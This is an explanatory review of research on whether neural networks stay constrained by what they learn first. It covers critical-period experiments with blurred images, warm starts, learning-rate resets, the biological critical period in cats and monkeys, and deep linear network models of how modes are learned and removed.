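# Do neural networks get stuck with what they learn first? Critical periods, primacy bias and the persistence of early learning

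## What it means for early learning to constrain later learning

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Several lines of research report that what a network learns early in training limits or shapes what it learns afterwards. The best-known case involves image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "truck". Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a classifier on blurred pictures first and sharp ones afterwards. Its final error was up to three times that of a classifier trained only on sharp ones, even though both had the same amount of training on sharp pictures.

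The phrase "stuck with what they learn first" covers at least three different claims about networks, and writers often count evidence for one as evidence for another.

### How a network trains

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and they are arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights and passes the results to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixels and the last outputs a score for each category. The layers in between compute quantities called features, such as one that indicates a vertical edge at a particular place in the image.

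The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the program takes a small batch of examples, works out for every weight how a slight increase would change the loss on that batch (these values together form the gradient), and moves all the weights a little in the direction that brings the loss down:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla L(w_t)$$

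Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ for the gradient of the loss, and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. An epoch is one full pass through the training data.

This formula depends on the past only through the current weights, so early learning affects later learning mainly through the weights it leaves behind. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists several other routes, including the running averages of past gradients that most modern training methods keep. A gradient influences those averages for only tens to hundreds of steps, too short a time for the first epochs of a long run to affect the last ones this way.

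The learning rate is a more serious complication. It sets the size of each training step, and it usually falls during training. Achille and colleagues started at 0.05 and multiplied the rate by 0.97 after every epoch, so by epoch 60 it was about a sixth of its initial value. A classifier that sees only blurred images until then has to learn from sharp ones in much smaller steps, and may seem unable to learn when it is only learning slowly. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, found that resetting the rate to its initial value after the blurred phase removed most of the harm. Achille and colleagues also saw the effect at a constant rate, which suggests that the falling rate is not the whole cause, although their constant rate was low, a fiftieth of the usual starting value.

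The effect of early learning also depends on how far the weights move during training. In the *lazy regime*, they barely move and the features stay almost as they were at the start, so the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. Early training therefore creates no new features for later training to build on or undo.

Large networks usually train in phases. Pretraining is the long first phase on broad data. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of a text from an enormous collection of writing. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues on narrower data, such as medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the network (called an agent) takes actions and receives a reward that scores the outcome, without being given the right answers. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Post-training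 is everything after pretraining, and for a language model it commonly mixes fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, unlike in ordinary classification, the agent's behaviour determines its data, so its early habits can affect later learning through the data it collects. For example, an agent that settles early on one corridor of a maze collects little experience of the others.

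### Three claims under one name

*Entrenchment* serves here as the general word for the idea that early learning constrains what comes later. It can mean any of the following:

- *Impaired later learning*: early training leaves the network worse at learning new material.
- *Persistence*: something learned early survives later training that does not reward it, or that works against it.
- *Path dependence*: the final network depends on the order or details of training, and not only on the data and the objective.

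The blurred-picture result is evidence of impaired later learning. It is weaker evidence of persistence, because a network could score poorly on sharp pictures whether or not it kept the features it formed on blurred ones. Pawlak attributes the impairment to persistence, writing that the network "learns patterns that limit its further adaptability, because they are challenging to overwrite". That may be true, but it has to be measured separately. A comparison with an all-sharp run also does not strictly establish path dependence, because the two runs had different data. Testing for path dependence requires giving the same blurred epochs at a different time. Achille and colleagues did this as well, and found that late blur did little or no harm.

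Path dependence can occur without any impairment measurable on the training task. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studied a simplified network in which two parallel pathways add up to one output. When one pathway was blocked for the first 150 epochs, the other learned all the features and kept them after the block ended. When the block came late in training, the two pathways ended up sharing the features equally. In both cases the whole network computed the same outputs from the same inputs.

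A network can also become worse at learning new skills without retaining its old ones. Suppose that most of the units inside a network have stopped responding to any input, so that further training can change only the few weights that still affect the output. Those changes may be enough to spoil an old skill, because almost any disturbance to finely adjusted weights does damage, but learning a new skill takes coordinated changes across many weights. This network has lost its *plasticity*, the ability to learn new material by further training, even though its old skill is easy to overwrite. The rapid loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new is called *catastrophic forgetting*, and a network can have both problems at once.

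Some training methods deliberately produce persistence without much impairment. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis describe fine-tuning methods that add a penalty to the loss when weights move away from their pretrained values, or when they move in directions that mattered for an earlier task. If the new task needs only movement in directions that the method does not penalize, the network can keep the old skill and learn the new one.

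The right remedy depends on how a network is stuck. Re-initialising part of it may restore plasticity but tends to erase what that part had learned. A penalty that protects old weights tends to preserve earlier learning but may reduce plasticity.

Path dependence is much the easiest of the three to demonstrate, and for that reason it proves the least. Take one training step on batch A and the next on batch B. The second step computes its gradient at weights that the first step has already moved, so swapping the batches changes where the pair of steps ends. For a small learning rate the gap between the two endpoints is roughly

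$$\eta^2 \,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients for the two batches, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the matrices of second derivatives, which measure how quickly each gradient changes as the weights move. Each such gap is tiny. If the loss had a single lowest point, further training would wash the gap out. The loss of a deep network has many low points, and small gaps can send two runs to different ones. Larger rearrangements of the data can have visible effects: *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes experiments on image classifiers whose convergence varied substantially with the order that researchers imposed on the training examples.

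None of this gives *early* data any special weight. Catastrophic forgetting is also a form of path dependence, but in that case the most recent data have the most influence. To support the idea that networks get stuck with what they learn first, an experiment has to show that data have more influence when they come earlier.

*Mode Dynamics* (2026) uses "path dependence" more narrowly, to mean that the effect of each recorded update depends on the weights at that moment. Its test compares one training run with a reconstruction that evaluates every update's effect at the starting weights. The two should nearly agree in the lazy regime. The test does not compare different training orders, so a positive result is not evidence of path dependence in the sense above.

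### The biological critical period

The idea of a *critical period* comes from neuroscience. It is an early window in which a temporary fault in the input does lasting harm that the same fault would not do later. In the early 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid shut in young kittens. Wiesel (1981) recounted in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that kittens whose eye stayed closed for their first three months were blind in that eye, and that the defect appeared to lie in the visual cortex. Adult cats showed no such change.

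Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, then closed the eye at different ages and for different lengths of time. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (Voss, 2013) summarizes their finding that susceptibility began early in the fourth week of life, stayed high for about three weeks and declined until the end of the third month. Closing the eye for three or four days during this period could do lasting damage.

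Closing both eyes did less harm than closing one, and more than half the cortical cells still responded to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that disuse alone did not explain the loss after one eye was closed; the open eye had taken over cells that the closed eye would otherwise have kept. Wiesel also described monkeys in which the effects of early closure could be reversed, but only for a limited time. Experimenters opened the closed eye and closed the other. When they did this at three or six weeks of age, nearly all the cells they recorded switched to responding to the eye that had been closed first. At one year, the switch had no effect.

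The human counterpart is amblyopia, poor vision in a structurally normal eye after abnormal visual input early in life. *Durable recovery from amblyopia with donepezil* puts its prevalence at 2–3%. Babies born with a cataract in one eye recover best if treatment begins before about four months of age, according to *Human deprivation amblyopia*. Adults who have had cataracts for years see normally after surgery.

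The usual explanation is biochemical. The maturing of inhibitory neurons in the cortex starts the critical period, and later changes act as brakes on plasticity and end it. One such brake is the perineuronal net, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around some of these neurons. *CDKL5 deficiency results in atypical subregion-specific expression of perineuronal nets* cites evidence that the nets build up in the visual cortex as the critical period ends, and that removing them in adult animals restores plasticity. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) dispute part of this account in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*. They argue that vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open, so no later event really starts the critical period, although it does end. They also argue that inhibition consolidates changes instead of starting them.

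Artificial networks have no maturing inhibitory neurons or perineuronal nets. Achille and colleagues took their result to suggest that critical periods may arise from information processing itself. The result shows that the pattern can occur without biochemistry, but not that brains and networks produce it in the same way, since similar curves can have different causes.

### Would broad tendencies learned first be the hardest to remove?

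A *broadly shared tendency* is a behaviour or internal structure that helps on many training tasks at once. The larger question behind this research is whether such tendencies would be especially hard to remove later if a network learned them first, as some arguments about the goals of AI systems assume. This is mainly a question about persistence. A fair test has to separate four factors that normally occur together: how early the network learns the tendency, how often it appears in the data, how broadly it is used, and how much else in the network depends on it.

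Suppose that a language model's knowledge of English word order survives heavy fine-tuning on unrelated material. It may have survived because the model learned it early, when the training steps were large and the features unformed. It may also have survived because nearly every English sentence in the training data reinforced it. Correct word order helps with almost any task in English, so if the fine-tuning data were in good English, they may have kept rewarding it, in which case its survival is not persistence at all. Or the fine-tuning may have exercised other skills that depend on word order, such as summarising, and any change to it would have made those skills worse.

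Each possibility calls for its own experiment:

| Factor | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Earliness | Whether the examples come at the start or later | Their number and content |
| Frequency | How often the pattern occurs | When it occurs |
| Breadth of use | Whether the pattern helps on one task or many | Its total number of occurrences |
| What is built on top | Whether the network goes on to learn skills that depend on the pattern | The pattern's own training |

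Ordinary training does not separate the effect of learning a pattern early from the effect of the pattern's strength. The simplified networks that Kleinman and colleagues analysed learn the strongest patterns in the data first, so observing that early-learned patterns last longer is not enough to tell whether timing or strength is responsible.

Biology offers some support for the last factor in the table. Gorzek and Trachtenberg point out that the primary sensory areas of the cortex become partly permanent and that higher areas use them as a foundation, which keeps perception consistent through life. But the brain has dedicated mechanisms for this, including a loss of plasticity at the synapses that bring sensory signals into the cortex. Ordinary gradient descent has no rule against altering a foundation. A foundation is protected only because the loss rises when the skills that depend on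 it get worse, and only while the training data still exercise those skills.

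## Image classifiers trained first on spoiled data

Most of the evidence for critical periods in networks comes from one experimental design. Researchers spoil the training images for a while, restore them, and measure how well the network performs at the end of training. They call the temporary fault a *deficit*.

Achille and colleagues, who introduced the design, used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they shrank every picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroys fine detail and leaves rough patches of colour. The network trained on the blurred pictures until epoch $t_0$, then on the originals for 160 more epochs, whatever the value of $t_0$. Blur that lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs severely harmed performance, raising the error as much as threefold.

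They then fixed the length of the blur at 40 epochs and varied when it began. The harm peaked at around epoch 30, when a normally trained network is still improving fast, and was slight or absent once accuracy had levelled off. Since the amount of blur stays the same, this version directly tests whether its timing matters. However, the learning rate fell throughout training, so late blur moved the weights less than early blur would have. This may account for some of the network's resistance to late blur.

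### Which faults do lasting harm

The interpretation depends mostly on three controls. Achille and colleagues turned the pictures upside down for the first part of training in one run and shuffled the category labels in another. Neither change did lasting harm. An upside-down truck still consists of edges and corners, so the early layers can stay much as they are, and shuffled labels require changes only near the output. In the third control, they replaced each picture with a pattern of random noise, and the network had to memorize its label. This did less damage than blur, even though blur preserves quite a lot of information about the photographs and noise contains none.

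Achille and colleagues conclude that blur leads the network to learn, falsely, that pictures have no fine structure. Lost time doesn't explain the harm, because noise should then have been the worst deficit, and it wasn't. The falling learning rate doesn't explain everything either, because starting with upside-down pictures did no harm, even though the rate had fallen just as much by the time the pictures were turned the right way up.

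The first layer's filters, the small patterns that layer responds to, fit this account. A normally trained network had many fine-grained filters, while one trained on blurred images past the critical period had smooth filters and didn't form fine-grained ones afterwards.

The effect also appeared in other networks, and it was sharper in ResNet-18, which has shortcut connections that carry signals past some of its 18 layers. These shortcuts help gradients reach the early layers, so weak gradients are an unlikely cause. A network with no built-in assumptions about images also had a critical period when trained on handwritten digits at a constant learning rate. Switching to Adam, a training method that rescales each weight's steps using running averages of past gradients, made little difference.

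Training first on blurred images did more harm to deeper networks. Without *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, the critical period was short and sharp. Stronger decay made it longer and more gradual. Achille and colleagues suggest that weight decay slows training and limits how far the higher layers can compensate for the blur, so training pushes the lower layers more strongly to learn new features.

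### Fisher information as a measure of plasticity

An artificial network keeps the same connections throughout training, but some of them come to matter much more than others. Achille and colleagues measured this by asking how far the network's predictions would move if its weights changed slightly. Write $p_w(y|x)$ for the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to category $y$ given picture $x$. For a small change $\delta w$, the shift in the predictions is proportional to $\delta w^{T} F\,\delta w$, where

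$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)^{T}\right]$$

is the *Fisher information matrix*. The pictures $x$ come from the training data, but the categories $y$ come from the network's own predictions, so $F$ measures sensitivity and says nothing about whether the predictions are right. The full matrix is too large to compute. Achille and colleagues used its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries:

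$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y|x)}\left[\lVert\nabla_w \log p_w(y|x)\rVert^{2}\right]$$

A weight that contributes little to this sum can change, or disappear altogether, with little effect on the output.

The trace rose steeply in the first epochs, then fell once accuracy began to level off while still improving slightly. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as a phase in which the network discards irrelevant detail. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same time as the trace.

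They also computed the trace for each layer separately. In a network that never saw blur, the middle layers held most of the information. Blur until epoch 100 moved it to the top layers, and it stayed there after the pictures became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, some of the information then shifted from the top layers to the middle layers. Achille and colleagues call this ability to redistribute information across layers "Information Plasticity", and they take its loss to mark the end of the critical period. Upside-down pictures left the distribution unchanged, which is consistent with their doing no lasting harm.

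The layer-by-layer result is the more informative of the two because it shows which layers changed. The match between the overall trace and sensitivity to blur is weaker evidence than it looks, since both curves have a single hump early in training and Achille and colleagues fitted one to the other with three adjustable constants. The trace also tends to fall as a network becomes confident in its predictions, because the gradients in the formula shrink towards zero. This can happen even if the network has not lost any ability to learn.

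A high trace can accompany either worse or better performance. Networks trained first on blurred images had a higher trace than normal ones and did worse. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) compared networks that differed in when weight decay was active, and found that a higher peak trace went with better final accuracy (a correlation of 0.92, against 0.29 for the trace at the end of training). Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that too high and too low a trace may both be harmful. The trace is therefore useful for studying early training, but it can't be used to measure how much plasticity a network has left.

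### Missing regularisation as a deficit

Golatkar and colleagues varied the *regularisation* instead of spoiling the pictures. Regularisation discourages a network from fitting its training examples in ways that fail on new ones. The researchers studied weight decay and data augmentation (random crops and mirror images of the training pictures) over 200 epochs.

Switching regularisation off after about epoch 100 did no measurable harm, but starting it late raised the test error. The error was about 5% with weight decay throughout and about 7% with weight decay only from epoch 50 onwards. Both runs finished with the same data and the same loss function, so comparing them gives better evidence of path dependence than comparing blurred and sharp training.

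Weight decay applied for only 50 epochs helped most when it started early. Starting at epoch 0, it raised accuracy by 1.92 percentage points over a network trained without it. Starting at epoch 25, it added 1.39 points, and at epoch 50, only 0.24. Data augmentation, by contrast, helped about equally throughout most of training.

The weights of the late-regularised networks kept moving after the change, but accuracy didn't improve. Golatkar and colleagues conclude that early regularisation steers a network into a region with many good solutions, and that it matters little which of these the network reaches.

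The falling learning rate also complicates this result. Each step multiplies the pull of weight decay by the learning rate, which by epoch 50 had dropped to about a fifth of its initial value, so weight decay was weaker in a late window than in an early one. The three accuracy gains therefore reflect the strength of weight decay as well as its timing. Strength can't be the full explanation, though, because the network still ended with smaller weights when weight decay started at epoch 50 than when it started at epoch 0.

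A test with a constant learning rate would have settled the question. Golatkar and colleagues tried a constant rate of 0.001 but called the result inconclusive because their networks made almost twice as many errors as usual. Achille and colleagues' network did converge at the same low constant rate, so their control still provides some evidence.

### Two sources of input

Training first on spoiled data can have lasting effects on a network with two inputs that barely show in its accuracy. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) split each CIFAR-10 picture into left and right halves and fed them into separate pathways that joined later in the network. They trained the network with the right half blurred for a number of epochs, then with both halves sharp for 180 more.

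To see which half each unit depended on, they held one half fixed and varied the other. Let $SV_i(R)$ be the variance in unit $i$'s response when only the right half changes, and $SV_i(L)$ the same for the left. Their measure, *relative source variance*, is

$$RSV_i = \frac{SV_i(R) - SV_i(L)}{SV_i(R) + SV_i(L)}$$

A value of 1 means the unit responds only to the right half, −1 only to the left, and 0 to both equally. After normal training, the units clustered around 0. When the right half had been blurred for long enough, they clustered around −1, and 180 further epochs with a clear right half did not reverse this. Accuracy fell much less, since the left half often suffices to identify the object. For the same reason, the later training put little pressure on the network to change.

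In another version of the experiment, both halves were always sharp, but for the first part of training they came from different pictures, and the correct answer was the category of one of them, chosen at random. Afterwards, almost every unit responded to only one half. Training the two pathways separately had left the network unable to combine them properly.

The damage was larger on a task that required the network to combine its inputs. Kleinman and colleagues gave a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) two frames from a video and had it name the action. For 20 of the 120 training epochs, the two frames came from unrelated videos. Final accuracy fell by up to 20%, depending on when this happened.

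Kleinman and colleagues prevented most of the harm by changing the task. They trained a second network to fill in hidden patches of the two frames, which forces it to use one frame to reconstruct the other, before training it to name actions. Mismatched frames early in training did this network little harm. The researchers attribute the critical period to competition between the inputs, which the reconstruction task removes. This explanation is plausible, and their analysis of simplified linear networks, covered in the next section, supports it. However, the two networks also differed in training length and learning rate, and the reconstruction network had a separate fine-tuning stage on intact videos, with a fresh warm-up of its learning rate, so the change of task may not explain the whole difference.

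### Good data, but less of it

None of these deficits is necessary for the effect. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, spoiled nothing at all. They trained a network on a random half of the data until it stopped improving, then continued on the full set. Engineers call this a *warm start*, and it looks like an obvious way to save computing time when new data arrive. The warm-started networks fitted the training data perfectly well, but most did worse on new pictures than networks trained on everything from fresh random weights:

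| Network and data (trained with Adam) | Accuracy, fresh start | Accuracy, warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Warm-starting did no significant harm to logistic regression, whose loss has no separate local minima where training could get stuck. A few epochs on half the data were enough to harm the ResNet. The gap was wider when the first portion of data was smaller.

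The impairment here was in *generalisation*, the network's accuracy on examples outside the training set. The network had no trouble learning the new examples themselves. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this loss from two others also called lost plasticity: being unable to fit new data, and fitting them more slowly.

Berariu and colleagues reproduced the warm-start gap in networks of every width and depth they tried. Moving gradually from half the data to the full set did not remove the gap, and adding the data in more stages widened it. Re-initialising a few layers was not enough to close it; they had to re-initialise the upper part of the network.

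Ash and Adams found a neater fix, which they call *shrink and perturb*. Before the new data arrive, it multiplies every weight by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \lambda\theta + \text{noise}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, the network matched the accuracy of a fresh start and trained much faster. In a simple network without bias terms or normalisation layers, shrinking alone leaves every classification unchanged, because it scales down all the category scores together and only makes the network less confident. In a ResNet, only extreme shrinking hurt performance. The network could therefore keep most of its earlier learning and still recover, so the problem seems to lie more in the state of its weights than in what it had learned about images. Ash and Adams point to the gradients, which after a warm start are much larger for new examples than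 for familiar ones. Shrinking the weights evens them out.

The evidence on weight penalties is mixed. In Ash and Adams's experiments, the penalties raised accuracy but didn't close the gap between warm and fresh starts. At the heaviest penalty, a fresh start reached 72.7% and a warm start 63.9%. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports a rerun of the setup, with training on half the data and then all of it. Weight penalties closed the gap in most of the small networks but gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger one.

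### Restoring the learning rate

In 2025, Pawlak repeated the blur experiment with ResNet-18 and produced the most direct challenge to the idea that the damage is irreversible. His accuracies were about a percentage point lower than the original, but the pattern was the same. He also tested a severe warm start, training first on only 1,000 pictures (2% of the training set), and it did more harm than the blur. Resetting the learning rate to 0.1 at the end of the deficit undid most of the harm from blur and all of the harm from the warm start.

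Resetting the learning-rate schedule helps the network recover, and it also makes the comparison fairer. In the original schedule, a network trained on blurred images for 140 epochs began its clean phase with a learning rate about a seventieth of the initial one, while the comparison network started on clean images at the full rate. After a reset, both networks train for 160 clean epochs on the same schedule and differ only in their starting weights. In Pawlak's results, that difference has very little effect.

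Restarting the learning rate at a higher value led to better recovery. After 20 or 40 epochs of blur, restarting it at 0.001, which is lower than the normal schedule would have set it, made the damage worse.

Pawlak's paper is a short, single-author preprint that covers one dataset and one type of network, and it mentions neither repeated runs nor error bars. These limits matter little for the warm-start half of the claim, because other groups had reached much the same result. Ash and Adams found combinations of learning rate and batch size that closed the gap. Berariu and colleagues, averaging over nine runs, found that a tenfold higher learning rate in the second stage reduced it substantially. They suspected that the rest of the gap remained because they never lowered the rate again to let the network settle. Pawlak's schedule does lower it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under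 Nonstationarity?* (2025) likewise reports that raising the effective learning rate (the step size relative to the size of the weights) again after a warm start closes the gap, though high rates made reinforcement learning unstable.

The evidence for blur is weaker because only Pawlak directly tested a reset there, but his result fits the original controls. Small steps can make the modest changes needed to recover from upside-down pictures, but they may never build the new lowest-layer filters that recovery from blur requires. On this account, lasting harm requires both an early phase that leaves a lot to rebuild and a later phase whose steps are too small to rebuild it. A low but constant learning rate would also cause this harm, as Achille and colleagues, Ash and Adams, and Berariu and colleagues all saw.

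Pawlak also tested without the reset to see which kinds of corruption matter. Changes to brightness and colour saturation did no measurable harm. Fog, frost and several moderate blurs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while coarse pixels, glass-like distortion and heavy compression lowered it more.

A deficit in only some categories is harder to spot because overall accuracy can stay high. Pawlak corrupted the pictures in one, two or five of the ten categories and left the rest clean. The trained networks often mistook pictures from clean categories for members of the corrupted ones. With five corrupted categories, they also made the reverse mistake, while errors among the always-clean categories did not increase. This is probably because the corruption itself helped identify the category during the deficit, so the networks learned to separate the two groups by a cue that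 was later removed. Pawlak writes that such deficits respond less well to the learning-rate reset, but gives no accuracies to show by how much.

### Early blur as a training aid

Babies are born with very blurred vision and usually end up seeing well, which seems to conflict with the idea that early blur is harmful. Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) based a training scheme on this observation in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using strongly blurred images for 13 epochs, less blurred images for 27 and mostly sharp images for the remaining 160. They present the results as a counterpoint to Achille and colleagues.

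The scheme cut ResNet-18's average error on pictures with noise, snow, blur and other corruptions from 25.0% to 18.8%, but raised its error on clean pictures from 5.2% to 6.9%. Raj and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy marginal, though it means about a third more mistakes, and the clean error of a ResNet-50 on a larger dataset rose from 11.0% to 16.0%. They concede that the critical-period result holds for accuracy on pictures like those in training. The two findings are compatible because Achille and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, which early blur lowers in both studies.

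It is less clear whether the *early* blur produces the robustness. The scheme keeps showing blurred pictures so that the network doesn't forget how to handle them, and about 20% of the pictures in the final 160 epochs are still blurred. Raj and colleagues also trained a network with 20% blurred pictures throughout and no early deficit. Its average error on corrupted pictures was 18.0%, against 17.6% for the full scheme in the same set of runs, and its error on clean pictures was lower (6.2% against 6.6%). Most of the benefit seems to come from including some blurred pictures throughout training, with little added by the early phase.

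In another of their comparisons, a network trained for 20 epochs on strongly blurred pictures and then for 180 epochs on only sharp ones had a clean error of 20.2%. That is far worse than Achille and colleagues' results would predict for so short a deficit. Raj and colleagues blame the network's forgetting of what it learned from blurred pictures, but it is hard to see why that should matter when the network trained on sharp pictures right up to the test. The figure needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

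### Whether the early learning itself survives

All these experiments score a network on the new task. Testing whether early learning persists would mean retesting the network on blurred pictures after the clean phase. Raj and colleagues did look at this while designing their scheme, and found that performance on blurred pictures fell steeply once training moved on to sharp ones, so they began mixing blurred pictures back in. Early blur can evidently harm performance on the new task even when the skill learned from it fades.

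Some internal traces last. The smooth filters in Achille and colleagues' network survived 160 epochs of sharp pictures, and so did the one-sided units in Kleinman and colleagues' split network. But later training continued to reward both, because sharp pictures contain coarse shapes as well as fine detail, and the left half of a picture remains useful after the right half improves. Neither trace was therefore tested by training that penalised it. Pawlak's category confusions are closer to persistence in the strict sense, because they are errors that trace back to the early data and that later training penalised.

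Only Ash and Adams directly examined how much of the early learning remains after a full recovery. They compared each warm-started network's final weights with its weights at the end of the first stage. When a higher learning rate or smaller batches had raised accuracy to that of a network trained from scratch, the two sets of weights were almost uncorrelated, and training had taken about as long as starting from scratch.

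## Mathematical models of training in stages

The experiments on image classifiers leave some doubt about whether the lasting harm comes from the early data or from details such as a falling learning rate. Mathematical models can omit those details. Most use a *deep linear network*, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. An ordinary network also applies a nonlinear function between layers, such as one that sets negative values to zero. Without that function, two layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ compute $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, which a single matrix could also compute. The extra layer still changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the other.

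### Strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations of such a network. They assumed very small training steps, small starting weights, and inputs that all vary equally and independently. Everything the network can learn is then contained in the table of correlations between inputs and outputs, $\Sigma$. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this table into *modes*:

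$$\Sigma = \sum_\alpha S_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{T}$$

Each mode links one pattern in the inputs, $v_\alpha$, to one pattern in the outputs, $u_\alpha$. Its singular value $S_\alpha$ measures how strong the link is in the data.

Let $s$ be the strength of the same link inside the network. It is the product of two weights, one leading from the input pattern to the middle layer and one leading from there to the output pattern. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to the remaining error, $S - s$. If the two weights are equal, which is roughly true when both start small, then

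$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2s\,(S - s)$$

with time measured in units of a constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because $s$ is tiny, speeds up as $s$ grows, and slows again as $s$ approaches $S$. The result is an S-shaped curve. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the time it takes is proportional to $1/S$, so the network learns strong modes first.

In a worked example calculated here from the equation, two modes start at $s = 0.01$. The mode with $S = 10$ reaches 99% of its final strength at $t \approx 0.58$, when the mode with $S = 1$ has reached about 3% of its own. The weaker mode reaches 99% at $t \approx 4.6$. In a single-layer network, both modes would reach 99% at $t \approx 4.6$.

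The order also depends on the network's initial weights. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024), a theoretical paper on two-layer networks, shows that a large enough difference between the layers' initial weights puts the network in the lazy regime, where every mode approaches its target at the same rate and the S-curves disappear. Learning in order of strength therefore depends on the network forming new features and does not follow from gradient descent alone.

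Broadly shared structure tends to have a large $S$. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) illustrate this in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* with a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The distinction between animals and plants involves all four items, so it accounts for more of the data than the distinction between birds and fish, which involves only two. It therefore has a larger singular value, and the network learns it earlier. They also prove that broader distinctions have larger singular values in data with a family-tree structure.

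If $n$ examples all share the same $k$ properties, the singular value $S$ of that pattern is proportional to $\sqrt{nk}$, so a set of properties shared by 100 examples is ten times as strong as the same set belonging to one. $S$ also increases with the number of outputs the pattern affects and the size of its effect on each. Because the model combines these three factors into one number, it can't be used to tell which of them matters for how long a pattern lasts.

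Broader distinctions do not always have larger singular values. Saxe and colleagues constructed data in which mid-level categories (such as birds) differ very sharply from one another, and the mid-level distinctions had larger singular values than the broader ones above them.

Their model also shows how a network can correct the mistakes a broad pattern causes without weakening the pattern. Partway through training, the network wrongly predicts to some degree that a salmon can fly, because the modes it has learned so far don't yet distinguish the salmon from the canary. This prediction weakens once the network learns the mode that separates birds from fish. The animal–plant mode stays at full strength throughout, and the later, narrower mode cancels its effect on the prediction that salmon can fly. Someone who looked only at the network's answer about salmon might conclude that training had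 removed the earlier pattern.

### Removing a learned mode

The equation for $s$ also describes what happens when the data change. Suppose the network has learned the strong mode completely, so that $s = 10$, and then trains on data in which the same input pattern appears but the output no longer follows. The target is now 0 and the equation becomes $ds/dt = -2s^2$, with the solution

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1/s_0 + 2t}$$

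where $s_0$ is the strength at the time of the change. The mode falls from 10 to 1 in 0.45 units of time, less than it took to learn. It needs 4.95 units in total to reach 0.1. If the original data then come back, it climbs from 0.1 to 99% of full strength in 0.46, compared with 0.58 the first time.

The fall is fast at first because the error and both weights are large, which makes both gradients large. It slows as the weights shrink, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. When $s$ reaches 0.1, the mode causes only a ten-thousandth of the squared error it caused when $s$ was 10. An ordinary test of the network's outputs would probably miss what remains of the mode, but it still speeds up relearning. This faster relearning of something that appears to have been forgotten is called *savings*, and speech models show it too.

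Extra layers make all of this more extreme. In a network with $D$ balanced layers, as Saxe and colleagues showed, the equation becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = D\, s^{\,2 - 2/D}\,(S - s)$$

The exponent is 0 for one layer, 1 for two and close to 2 for very many. Applied to the same example, the formula gives these times (again calculated here):

| Layers | First learning, 0.01 to 9.9 | Removal, 10 to 1 | Removal, 10 to 0.1 | Relearning, 0.1 to 9.9 |
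|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 4.95 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 5.37 | 0.25 |

With one layer, the residue gives no noticeable advantage in relearning. With three, it halves the time.

Under direct contradiction, a two-layer network takes 0.05 units of time to lose half of a mode of strength 10, and 0.5 units to lose half of a mode of strength 1. After 4.95 units, the two modes have fallen to 0.10 and 0.09, so their original strengths barely affect what remains. These results don't support the idea that strong, early-learned patterns are the hardest to remove.

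In this model, a strong mode survives if the later data omit its input pattern rather than contradict what the network learned about it. Without that pattern, the data produce no error for the mode, so its gradient is zero and $s$ stays at 10 for as long as training lasts.

### Reversing a mode

Later data can also require the opposite of what the network learned, such as a target of −10 instead of 10. $s$ then has to pass through zero, where both weights and their gradients are small. If the weights are exactly equal, $s$ is the square of a number and cannot become negative, so it shrinks to zero and stays there.

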